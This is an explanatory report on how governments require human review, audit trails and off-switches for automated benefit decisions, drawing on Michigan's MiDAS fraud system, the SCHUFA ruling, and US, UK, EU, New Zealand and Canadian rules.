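# Human review, auditability and the off-switch in government AI that decides about citizens

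## What the three requirements are and why governments adopted them

Public bodies in many countries use computer systems to help decide who receives unemployment pay, disability care and other benefits, and who must pay money back. A mistake can leave a household without income, so many governments now require three things of these systems: human review, which means a person can change the decision; auditability, which means there is a record from which others can reconstruct and explain the decision; and an off-switch, which is a way to stop the system. These requirements matter most for adverse decisions, those that refuse, cut, stop or reclaim something, or impose a penalty.

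Two organisations usually share responsibility. The provider, often a private contractor, supplies the system. The deployer is the public body that uses the system, and it owes the citizen a lawful decision whoever wrote the software.

### One benefit decision, from application to payment

A woman loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit. The office checks her identity, asks her former employer why she left, compares her stated wages with tax records, applies the eligibility rules, sets a weekly amount, writes to her and pays or refuses. Every couple of weeks she reports whether she is still out of work. Months or years later the office may review the claim and demand money back.

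A system can be used at any of these points. It can sort incoming claims into simple and difficult ones, score each for the risk of error or fraud, recommend an outcome, make the decision, or draft the letter. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An estimate that a claim probably contains an error is a prediction, and a proposal to stop the payment is a recommendation. The decision is made when a person or program adopts that proposal, and execution follows when the transfer is stopped.

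The stage at which a system enters a decision affects how far people can still use their own judgement. In Arkansas, Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of paid care a week based on a nurse's assessment. His hours fell to 32 after the state adopted an allocation tool, though his condition had not changed, according to Brown, Richardson and colleagues' study of lawsuits over such tools, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*.

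### Fixed rules, learned scores and generated text

The oldest kind of system follows rules that people wrote. Brown and colleagues compare it to a flowchart. For example, the program checks whether a person is unemployed and, if so, whether her employer laid her off or she qualifies under another category. The same answers always lead to the same result, and anyone who can read the rules can work out why a claim failed. The rules may still misstate the law, or the data may be wrong.

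To build a statistical scoring system, developers collect old claims whose outcome the office knows (say, whether an investigator later found an overpayment), and a program searches for the weights on features such as missing documents or number of employers that best separate the good claims from the bad. For a new claim, the system combines the features using those weights and returns a number, such as 0.83. Someone must choose the number above which the office acts. The score describes how claims with similar features turned out before, so its accuracy depends on that history. In 2011, Idaho adopted a tool that turned an assessor's answers about feeding, dressing and other needs into a personal care budget. A judge found that its makers had used a small, unrepresentative data set. The state also skipped the yearly recalibration it knew the tool needed, and had no process for auditing whether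 the budgets met people's needs.

A generative model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produces text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Given a case file and an instruction, it uses the same kind of prediction to write a summary, a recommendation or a letter. Many of these systems choose among likely continuations partly at random, so a second run on the same file can give different wording and sometimes a different conclusion. The reasons in a generated letter can also read smoothly without matching the office's actual grounds for the decision.

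### The requirements and how they depend on one another

Human review includes human involvement and human intervention. Human involvement means that a person takes part in making a decision before it takes effect, as when a caseworker checks a proposed termination of payments while they are still running. Human intervention means that a person reviews an automated decision after it is made, at the request of the person affected.

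Auditability means that someone who was not present can reconstruct and explain a single decision. This requires an audit trail, which is a stored record of the inputs, system version, output, human action and reasons. One way to check the trail is replay, which means rerunning a past case from its record to see whether the output is the same. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations to the US government, calls reproducibility crucial because a person cannot effectively challenge a decision that the agency itself cannot reproduce.

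The off-switch is the technical means and the assigned authority to stop a system or one of its functions. It needs a fallback plan for what happens to cases and payments while the system is off. Without one, a benefits office that shuts down its system may stop paying everyone.

An invented office shows why none of these works well alone. Its system proposes 8,000 benefit terminations a month, and 6% of them, or 480, are wrong: the facts and the law, correctly applied, would have left the payment in place. The other 7,520 are right. Nothing on the screen marks which are which. (The 6% is a share of proposed terminations only, so it leaves out anyone whose benefit the system should have questioned and did not.)

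A reviewer who sees only "terminate" can do little except agree or guess. She needs an explanation, for instance that the claimant's income exceeded the limit in March, with the figure and its source. That explanation is useful only if a record shows which figure and which version of the rules the system used; otherwise it is a reconstruction after the fact. If one misread wage file causes most of the 480 errors, each reviewer sees only a few odd cases. The pattern appears only when someone compares the reviewers' corrections with the audit trails and finds the same file behind them. A manager needs that evidence to switch off the wage check. Landau and colleagues similarly advise agencies to monitor the volume and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to flaws that call for redesign or decommissioning.

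### The legal origin: France, 1978, to the GDPR

The idea that a machine alone should not decide about a person predates most of the systems governments now use. France's early data law covered automated decisions, unlike others such as that of the German state of Hesse. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the French provision to the scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link everything the state held on each citizen through a single identifier. Legislators had also read about "crime coefficients" in the United States. They conceded that human decisions are fallible too, but feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

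The French Senate's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), which Parliament adopted on 21 December 1977, became law in 1978. Under Article 2, no administrative or private decision that assessed human behaviour could be based solely on automated processing that profiled the person, and no such court decision could be based on it even partly. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. These two articles contain early forms of human review and auditability. The closest equivalent to an off-switch was the regulator's power to order security measures in exceptional circumstances, up to the destruction of the data carriers.

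The European Commission took up the French idea in its drafts of 1990 and 1992 for two reasons. One was that people lose any influence over a decision that an institution bases on their "data shadow" alone. The other was that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it. Researchers now call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. Putting a person in the process addresses the first concern, but that person may still rely too heavily on the computer's result.

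Article 15 of the resulting 1995 directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. If "solely" is read literally, an official could defeat this right with a single click. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) argued for a looser reading, under which a decision made formally in a person's name still counts as automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result. This is close to today's definition of a solely automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement. Bygrave also saw that the directive's right to know the logic of a decision requires decision-makers to understand that logic themselves, and therefore to document it and keep the documents to hand.

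Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 kept the rule. During drafting, the European Parliament wanted the article to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text kept only "solely". Where the regulation permits such decisions on the basis of contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. American law developed similar protections through due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency cuts off welfare.

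### MiDAS: Michigan, 2013 to 2015

Djeffal notes that the French legislators were describing a distant scenario. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched a system close to that scenario, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). MiDAS used fixed rules to find fraud, although fraud under state law requires an intentional misrepresentation, and so a judgement about someone's state of mind. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* gives the fullest account of the steps MiDAS followed.

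MiDAS compared the quarterly wages that employers reported with the weeks in which a person had drawn benefits. If the employer gave no weekly breakdown, the program spread the quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the seven on benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme later used similar averaging. The program flagged mismatches, and the claimant was sent a questionnaire through their online account or at their last known postal address. The alert emails did not mention fraud. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and failing to respond led to a default finding of deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers, such as "I needed the money", led to the same finding, even if the person denied any intent.

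The system then sent notices automatically, followed by a demand for the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that sum, with interest at 1% a month. If the person neither appealed nor paid, the system issued the order to intercept tax refunds, and the agency could go on to garnish wages. Even an appeal did not always stop collection. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. Three months later it declared its own findings "null and void", according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

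Staff did take part in some cases. They could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire, but they decided cases using the same decision trees as the program. One of the contractors, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud". The records were also poor. The fraud notice gave no reason for believing that the claimant had acted on purpose. The system logged automatic steps under the word "batch", and "batch" had moved the cases of one claimant, Hyon Pak, from pending to closed. Yet an agency employee testified to seeing no sign of automatic adjudication in Pak's file.

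The agency plainly had the technical means to use an off-switch, because it turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after launch and four months after a group of claimants had sued. Appeals had given little warning, since only 4,955 of roughly 67,700 fraud cases went through the appeals process and many people learned of the finding after the deadline had passed. There was also a financial incentive to keep the system running. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund receiving penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million. Stopping new decisions left the old ones in force, and in 2016 Pak lost a tax refund because of a MiDAS finding.

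The error rate most often quoted is 93%. It comes from a first re-examination in which, by the count in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), 20,965 of 22,427 cases turned out not to be fraud. The complete review is the better source. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers every case in which the person had not appealed:

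| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Opened by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

The fraud cases of the period, including the appealed ones, involved 49,910 people. The federal court's figure of 67,740 "individuals" almost exactly matches the state's total of cases, so it is probably a count of cases too. A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but without intending fraud, which carried a penalty of four times the debt.

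The gap between 85% and 44% does not by itself show the value of a human investigator, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Even 44% is a very high reversal rate for decisions that a person had handled. The investigators seem to have worked from the same bad evidence as the program. In an interim count covering the first half of their cases, 72% of the reversals involved averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

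The agency refunded about $20.8 million, but damages took longer. In the federal suit, the court refused to let the claimants proceed as a class, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case. In 2023 the appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. But in Bauserman's suit in the state courts, Michigan's Supreme Court held in 2022, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for such violations of due process. A $20 million settlement won final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that just over 3,000 people shared it. An earlier ruling had started the six-month limit for claims at the first seizure of property, which excluded people whose money the agency had first taken more than six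 months before they filed.

The share of fraud findings made by computer is still disputed. During the first lawsuit, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might have come from "auto-adjudication". Its own review later classed 64% of the unappealed cases as resolved by computer program. The court noted that the parties used "auto-adjudication" inconsistently, and the figures probably differ because of how much staff had to do before a decision no longer counted as automated.

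## Deciding which systems and decisions are covered

An office must first classify its system, because most of these requirements apply only above some threshold. Under the US federal rules, the threshold depends on how much weight an AI output carries in a decision. Under UK law, it depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act lists the uses it covers, and Canada scores each system with a questionnaire. The same system can therefore face strict duties in one country and almost none in another.

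### A model that chooses benefit claims for review

In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department said staff would make all the decisions.

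The reviews are part of Targeted Case Review, a programme that began in 2022. Reviewers ask claimants for evidence and look for unreported changes in their circumstances. Claimants who do not respond can have their payments suspended and eventually lose their claim. By spring 2025 the programme had reviewed over a million claims, and the department was aiming for 5,930 full-time reviewers, some working for a contractor, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). In *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) cites a departmental estimate that about 30% of reviews find something incorrect.

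DWP has said that these reviews "are not fraud investigations". In October 2026 it also told an MP in a written answer, *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Both statements are compatible with the trial, because a model can choose a claim for review and a reviewer can later suspect fraud and refer it. The distinction between review and fraud investigation matters for classification because some regimes list fraud detection by name.

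### The US test: a principal basis for the decision

In April 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, sent federal agencies *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a set of instructions known as memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum does not define "principal basis", so an agency has to judge how much of a decision rests on the output.

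AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot take a system out of that category just by adding a caseworker. Suppose a learned model produces the invented office's 8,000 proposed terminations a month and caseworkers sign them. If the caseworkers mostly rely on the model's output, then despite their signatures, that output is still a principal basis for the terminations.

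The memorandum presumes that some uses meet its definition, including deciding requests for critical federal benefits, determining whether someone remains eligible, detecting fraudulent use of government services, and deciding penalties connected with benefits. To rebut the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must then publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

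Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a route to appeal. They had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices, and must safely stop using AI that does not comply.

The memorandum also exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration, provided the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency records the certification centrally. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable and, where possible, let people opt in or out. However, the memorandum does not define "limited" numerically. A pilot covering 5% of the invented office's proposed terminations would handle 400 a month, of which about 24 would be wrong, and those errors would affect people just as they would in a full deployment.

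Under a waiver, by contrast, the system remains high-impact but the agency drops one or more of the practices. The chief AI officer must find in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify the waiver each year and must report it to the budget office within 30 days. Vought also requires a public summary of each waiver.

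If a US federal agency ran the British trial, it would still be on the list despite the claim that reviews are not fraud investigations, because the reviews help determine continued eligibility. It is harder to tell whether the model's choice meets the "principal basis" test. The choice is plainly the main reason for opening a review, but it may not be the main reason for ending a payment, because the reviewer gathers fresh evidence first. However, the definition covers actions as well as decisions, so opening a review could meet it if the effect on the claimant is significant. The agency could probably use the pilot exemption during the trial. For a national rollout, it would have to follow the minimum practices or make a written case for leaving them out.

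The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it would not bind a state body such as Michigan's unemployment agency. It also gives the public no enforceable rights.

### The UK test: meaningful human involvement

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and solely automated if no one was meaningfully involved in taking it. If a decision is both, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about it and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026, as Huq (2026) notes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*.

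In draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that approving or refusing a benefit has a legal effect. It also says that meaningful human involvement must come before the decision takes effect and happen in every case, so occasional spot checks are not enough. (The next section covers what else makes involvement meaningful.) Ministers could move this boundary through regulations, approved by Parliament, declaring that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

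Here a human reviewer can take a decision out of scope, which is the opposite of the American approach. Huq points out that the safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the outcome. If the invented office's caseworkers really assess each proposed termination, Article 22C does not apply, even though they may still approve many of the 480 wrong ones. The claimants would have to rely on ordinary appeals and general public law, such as a public body's duty to make reasonable inquiries before it decides.

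The British trial contains two possible decisions. One is the outcome of the review, which falls outside Article 22C if staff assess the evidence properly. The other is the model's selection of claims for review. This probably qualifies, because the ICO draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence later actions or engage someone's rights. It is less clear whether the selection is a *significant* decision. A request for bank statements does not reduce anyone's benefit, but a claimant who is too ill to answer may lose theirs. The regulator advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone in mixed cases like this, unless they can reliably identify who will be seriously affected. The DWP would find this difficult across a million claims.

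If the choice of claims is a significant decision and nobody is meaningfully involved in it, Article 22B may also restrict the DWP. It allows solely automated decisions that use special category data, such as data about health or racial origin, only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either authorised by law or necessary for a contract. According to CPAG, Targeted Case Review uses special category data. If the new model does too, the department would have to work out whether Article 22B applies before treating the model's choice of claims as a mere administrative step.

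### When a score is itself the decision

In EU countries the original Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, and it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to use that word to avoid the article, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in outline. SCHUFA held that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

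The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation of an automated decision, and the bank would usually not know how the score worked. Whether calculating a score is covered therefore depends on how far the person who signs the final decision relies on it.

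The Court set no percentage for "strongly", and a simple rate of agreement would be a poor measure. In the invented office, 7,520 of the 8,000 proposed terminations are right, so a perfect reviewer would accept 94% of the proposals, while a reviewer who never opened a file would accept 100%. Because the rates differ by only six points, an assessor would also need to know which proposals the reviewer rejected and what she looked at.

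One way to reduce caseworkers' reliance on a score is to hide it from them. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, reports that caseworkers do not see the risk scores from another DWP algorithm and receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. Foxglove concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review. This differs greatly from the bank's use of the SCHUFA score. A model that picks which claims to review cannot fully hide its scores, because a claim's selection reveals something about its score.

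Dutch public bodies use algorithms to choose which tax returns and benefit claims an official will check, and there has been a dispute over whether Article 22 applies to this selection. One side argues that it does not, because only the official's decision affects the person's tax or benefit, and anyone may face a check. The other side, which includes the Dutch data protection authority, holds that selection can itself fall under the article, because the algorithm alone may determine who faces a check, and the check may delay a payment or intrude on private life.

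If selection by a risk profile counts as an Article 22 decision, a Dutch agency would generally need specific legislation to authorise it. Dutch law lets public bodies make some solely automated decisions where a public task makes them necessary, but this exception excludes decisions based on profiling, which means automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour.

*SCHUFA* only partly supports the broader view. When a score determines which files an official opens, the office clearly draws strongly on it for that purpose. But Article 22 also requires a legal or similarly significant effect, and the ruling does not establish that a check has one. A check that holds up a month's rent money probably does, while a quick look at a tax return that the taxpayer never hears about probably does not. It seems sensible to classify selection tools by what happens to people during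 the check.

The British trial would face the same problem under EU law. If about 30% of reviews find something incorrect, an estimate for the programme rather than the new model, most end without a correction. Selection therefore does not determine the result in the way that a low SCHUFA score led to a loan refusal. The ruling is more likely to cover the decision to open a review. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it.

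### The EU AI Act: listed uses, exceptions and dates

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, while the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. As in the United States, human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

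An applicant might find the limits of the list odd. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, cites tools that assess applications for public permits or licences as an example of systems outside the high-risk category whose biases can still keep certain groups from public services. A model that scores benefit applicants may therefore be high-risk while a similar model for taxi licences is not.

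Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter.
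- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before the system reaches the market or enters service. It must also register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept the registration duty but reduced the information required, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

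A model that scores individual claimants on their personal data would almost certainly be profiling them. That would rule out the exception for preparatory work, which a supplier of the British model might claim because a person carries out the review. The supplier would have a better argument that choosing a claim for review is not a use listed in Annex III. But the review is meant to find out whether the claimant still qualifies for the money, and choosing the claim is the first step in that evaluation.

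The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027, and its recitals blame late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. A separate date, 2 August 2030, appears in Article 111(2), which deals with systems that already exist when the duties begin. Together the two dates work as follows:

| High-risk system under Annex III | When the duties apply |
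|---|---|
| First reaches the market or enters service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start, including for public authorities |
| Earlier system not intended for public authorities | Only if its design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027 |
| Earlier system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, or sooner if its design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027 |

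The 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities was already in the Act of 2024, and its place in Article 111(2) ties it to earlier systems. A benefits office that commissions a new system for 2028 should therefore not plan on having until 2030 to comply. Some summaries obscure this. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives 2030 as a new deadline in place of 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attaches the 2030 date to "any type" of system for public authorities.

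The dates give public bodies an incentive to put systems into service early. A system that enters service in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years before its public deployer had to comply, provided nobody significantly changed its design. The GDPR applies throughout, so claimants would still have whatever protection Article 22 gives them.

### New Zealand's standard and Canada's impact levels

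New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development issued its latest Automated Decision-Making Standard on 7 May 2026, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). The standard applies when the ministry proposes to automate a decision that could affect someone's entitlement to or eligibility for support, or the obligations, other requirements or sanctions that come with it. A decision is any choice between two or more possible actions, including an operational one. The standard does not cover decisions that a person is substantially involved in making, because it does not count them as automated.

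That wording might cover the British model more easily than Article 22A does. Choosing a claim for review is an operational decision, and the review requires the claimant to produce evidence. An assessor would not have to show that having to produce evidence is as serious as losing a benefit. The standard would probably apply if the model's choice led straight to a review, but not if an official considered each claim first and played a substantial part in choosing it. The ministry's chief executive can approve exceptions.

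Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, covers systems that federal departments use to make an administrative decision about a client or an assessment related to one. It reaches systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Once a system is within scope, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about matters such as the system's design, its data, the people it affects and how easily someone could reverse its effects. The answers earn points, and the share of the maximum determines the impact level:

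| Score | Level | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none, brief and reversible |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible |
| 51–75% | III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible |

At Levels I and II, the system may make a decision without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Other requirements, such as those for outside review of the system and for how detailed the explanation must be, also increase with the level.

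Departments also earn points on the questionnaire for measures that reduce risk, such as consultation and checks on data quality. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose the invented office's system scores 58%, which is Level III. The deduction brings it below 50% and into Level II, where the office may terminate payments without a human decision. Good preparation can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision even if the system still makes the same 480 wrong proposals. The office would be wise to look at the score before the deduction as well.

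Canada's directive would probably cover the British model, because choosing a claimant for review involves an assessment that supports later decisions about the claim. The directive excludes systems in a test environment, which fits a model run on old claims whose results nobody acts on. The exclusion is a much poorer fit for a trial that sends real claimants for review, because the system is already in use for them.

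### Systems that only follow written rules

Michigan's MiDAS and the income-averaging step in Australia's Robodebt scheme both applied rules that people had written. Yet several of these regimes exclude, or may exclude, such systems.

Vought's definition of AI leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It also states that no system is too simple to qualify because of a lack of technical complexity. A statistical score that combines three facts about a claimant can therefore be high-impact AI, while a program with thousands of written rules cannot. The EU AI Act draws a similar line in its recitals, which exclude systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people. (A system that draws its own inferences from encoded knowledge can still count as AI.)

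The UK statute contains no such exclusion. The doubt comes from the ICO's draft, under which a system makes its own decision only if it assesses someone's data in some way, not if it just applies a rule that people fixed beforehand. In the ICO's example, a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, so the decision is still the business's when its system rejects a card.

That reasoning works for payment cards, because whoever sets the rule knows exactly what will happen to each type of card. It is much weaker for benefits. The people who wrote MiDAS's rules did not know when a given claimant had earned her wages or why she had ticked a particular answer, yet the program drew conclusions about both. One could fairly call this an evaluation of personal information, which would make it a decision even under the draft. But the draft sets no limit on what counts as a simple rule,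 so an agency that wanted to avoid Article 22C could argue that all its rules are simple.

There is a reasonable case for excluding some rules, because without a limit, duties meant for AI could extend to every spreadsheet that adds up a payment. Written rules are also easier to check, since anyone who can read them can compare them with the law, which is impossible with thousands of learned weights. But the harm depends on whether anyone actually finds the errors. If the invented office replaced its learned model with written rules and they produced the same 480 wrong terminations, the same number of people would stand to lose their payments. An office could also train a model, see which features it relies on, and write those features into a fixed checklist, and the resulting system would arguably not be AI.

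The regimes differ on both rules and human involvement:

| Regime | Does human involvement take a decision out of scope? | Does it cover systems that only follow written rules? |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | No |
| UK Article 22A | Yes, if meaningful | Yes on the words of the statute; doubtful for simple rules under the regulator's draft |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, subject to *SCHUFA* | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
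| EU AI Act | No | No, if people alone defined the rules |
| New Zealand's standard | Yes, if substantial | Yes, it names "known business rules" |
| Canada's directive | No | Yes |

A test like New Zealand's would cover the fraud cases that Michigan's MiDAS system resolved alone, but not those in which an investigator played a substantial part. Yet the agency later reversed 44% of the findings in cases that went to an investigator. Canada's approach would cover both groups, although its directive is an internal government policy and applies only to federal bodies. To cover every case in a system like MiDAS, a legislature would need to include written rules and keep the duties in place after a person joins the process.

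## Specifying human review before a decision takes effect

A public body that relies on human involvement must be able to show what the person did. In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the national tax administration could not show that its human involvement was meaningful (Dagblad010, *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond*, 2026). The administration fell short on ten of the twelve points the authority examined. The government called the findings sharp and clear when it presented them to parliament (1848.nl, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

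The authority had raised the problem 15 months earlier in its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), which counted more than 100 tools that the administration used to select cases for extra attention. The administration reported human involvement for over three quarters of them, reported none for almost 15%, and did not know for a few. The authority replied that the administration still had to find out whether this involvement was meaningful. That requires first deciding what a reviewer must be able to do and what evidence would show that she did it.

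### The UK regulator's five criteria

In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
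- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The timing criterion is the easiest to check. Suppose the invented office's system sends out termination letters and stops payments overnight, and caseworkers review the list the next morning. The terminations were solely automated, however careful the caseworkers are, because they took effect before anyone reviewed them.

A reviewer can have the ability to influence an outcome without the authority to alter it, or the reverse, though the draft does not explain how the two differ. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes a manager who receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system. This manager has the authority to alter the outcome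 but lacks the practical means. A junior caseworker who has a working "reject" button and a standing instruction not to use it has the means but lacks the authority.

Training has to cover the particular system. A caseworker who has completed a general course on AI may still not know that a wage check averages a quarter's pay, as Michigan's MiDAS did, or which claimants this harms.

The criterion on relevant data covers only the data and factors "on which the decision was based", which in Michigan were the averaged wages. A reviewer who studied those averages closely would meet the criterion as worded and still confirm a false finding. One of the ICO's examples has the same weakness. An HR manager issues a warning after reviewing lateness data from a clocking-in system, and the ICO counts this as meaningful involvement without mentioning whether the manager asked why the employee was late.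 The five criteria are not exhaustive, so an office can and should add one about evidence the system never had.

The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person. If the hypothetical office spot-checked 5% of its 8,000 proposed terminations, 400 could have meaningful human involvement and the other 7,600 would be solely automated. The office also cannot count a clerk who only types in the data, or the people who designed the system, because they finished their work long before any claimant's case arose. The regulator wants extra scrutiny where a decision relies heavily on profiling, since reviewers may find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge.

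Finally, the organisation should keep a record of *how* the person was involved. A name and a time show only that someone clicked.

These criteria could still change. The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also planned, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*. An office writing a specification now can reasonably use the draft, but should keep the wording easy to amend.

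### The Dutch authority's questions

The Dutch data protection authority consulted on *Meaningful Human Intervention* in March 2025 and published the final guidance that July. The authority uses "intervention" for both a person's part in making a decision and a review afterwards, but it wrote the guidance mainly for the first. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final text keeps the draft's four headings (human, technology and design, process, and governance) and includes override rates among the things to monitor.

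The guidance consists of questions and examples, and the consultation draft said it was not a checklist. The authority still uses it in supervision. Its 2025 letter to the tax administration cites the final text for the view that time pressure or an unclear system can undermine an employee's contribution so much that the decision still counts as solely automated.

One of the draft's questions about human reviewers is whether they have more information than the algorithm, or can get it. This fills the gap in the British criterion. In the draft's version of the lateness example, the reviewer notices that the employee had a dental appointment that day. In other examples, a misplaced comma makes an amount look fraudulent, or an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. The letter to the tax administration confirms that the authority still takes this broad view: a review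 may not be meaningful if the employee cannot obtain all the relevant data, including anything more the person concerned could supply.

Gathering more information is not always better, however, because a request for documents can burden the claimant, and the law restricts the use of sensitive data such as health records. In its draft, the authority therefore suggests training reviewers in when to request more and what the alternatives are. It also asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, which is a good test of competence. If no single person has both the benefits expertise and the technical knowledge the job needs, the authority suggests a team.

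The questions about technology and design cover what the reviewer sees and in what order. People tend to hold on to the first information they receive, an effect known as anchoring, so a file that opens with the words "potential fraudster" influences the reader from the start. A red risk score can do the same. Even sorting files alphabetically by place may matter, because someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer.

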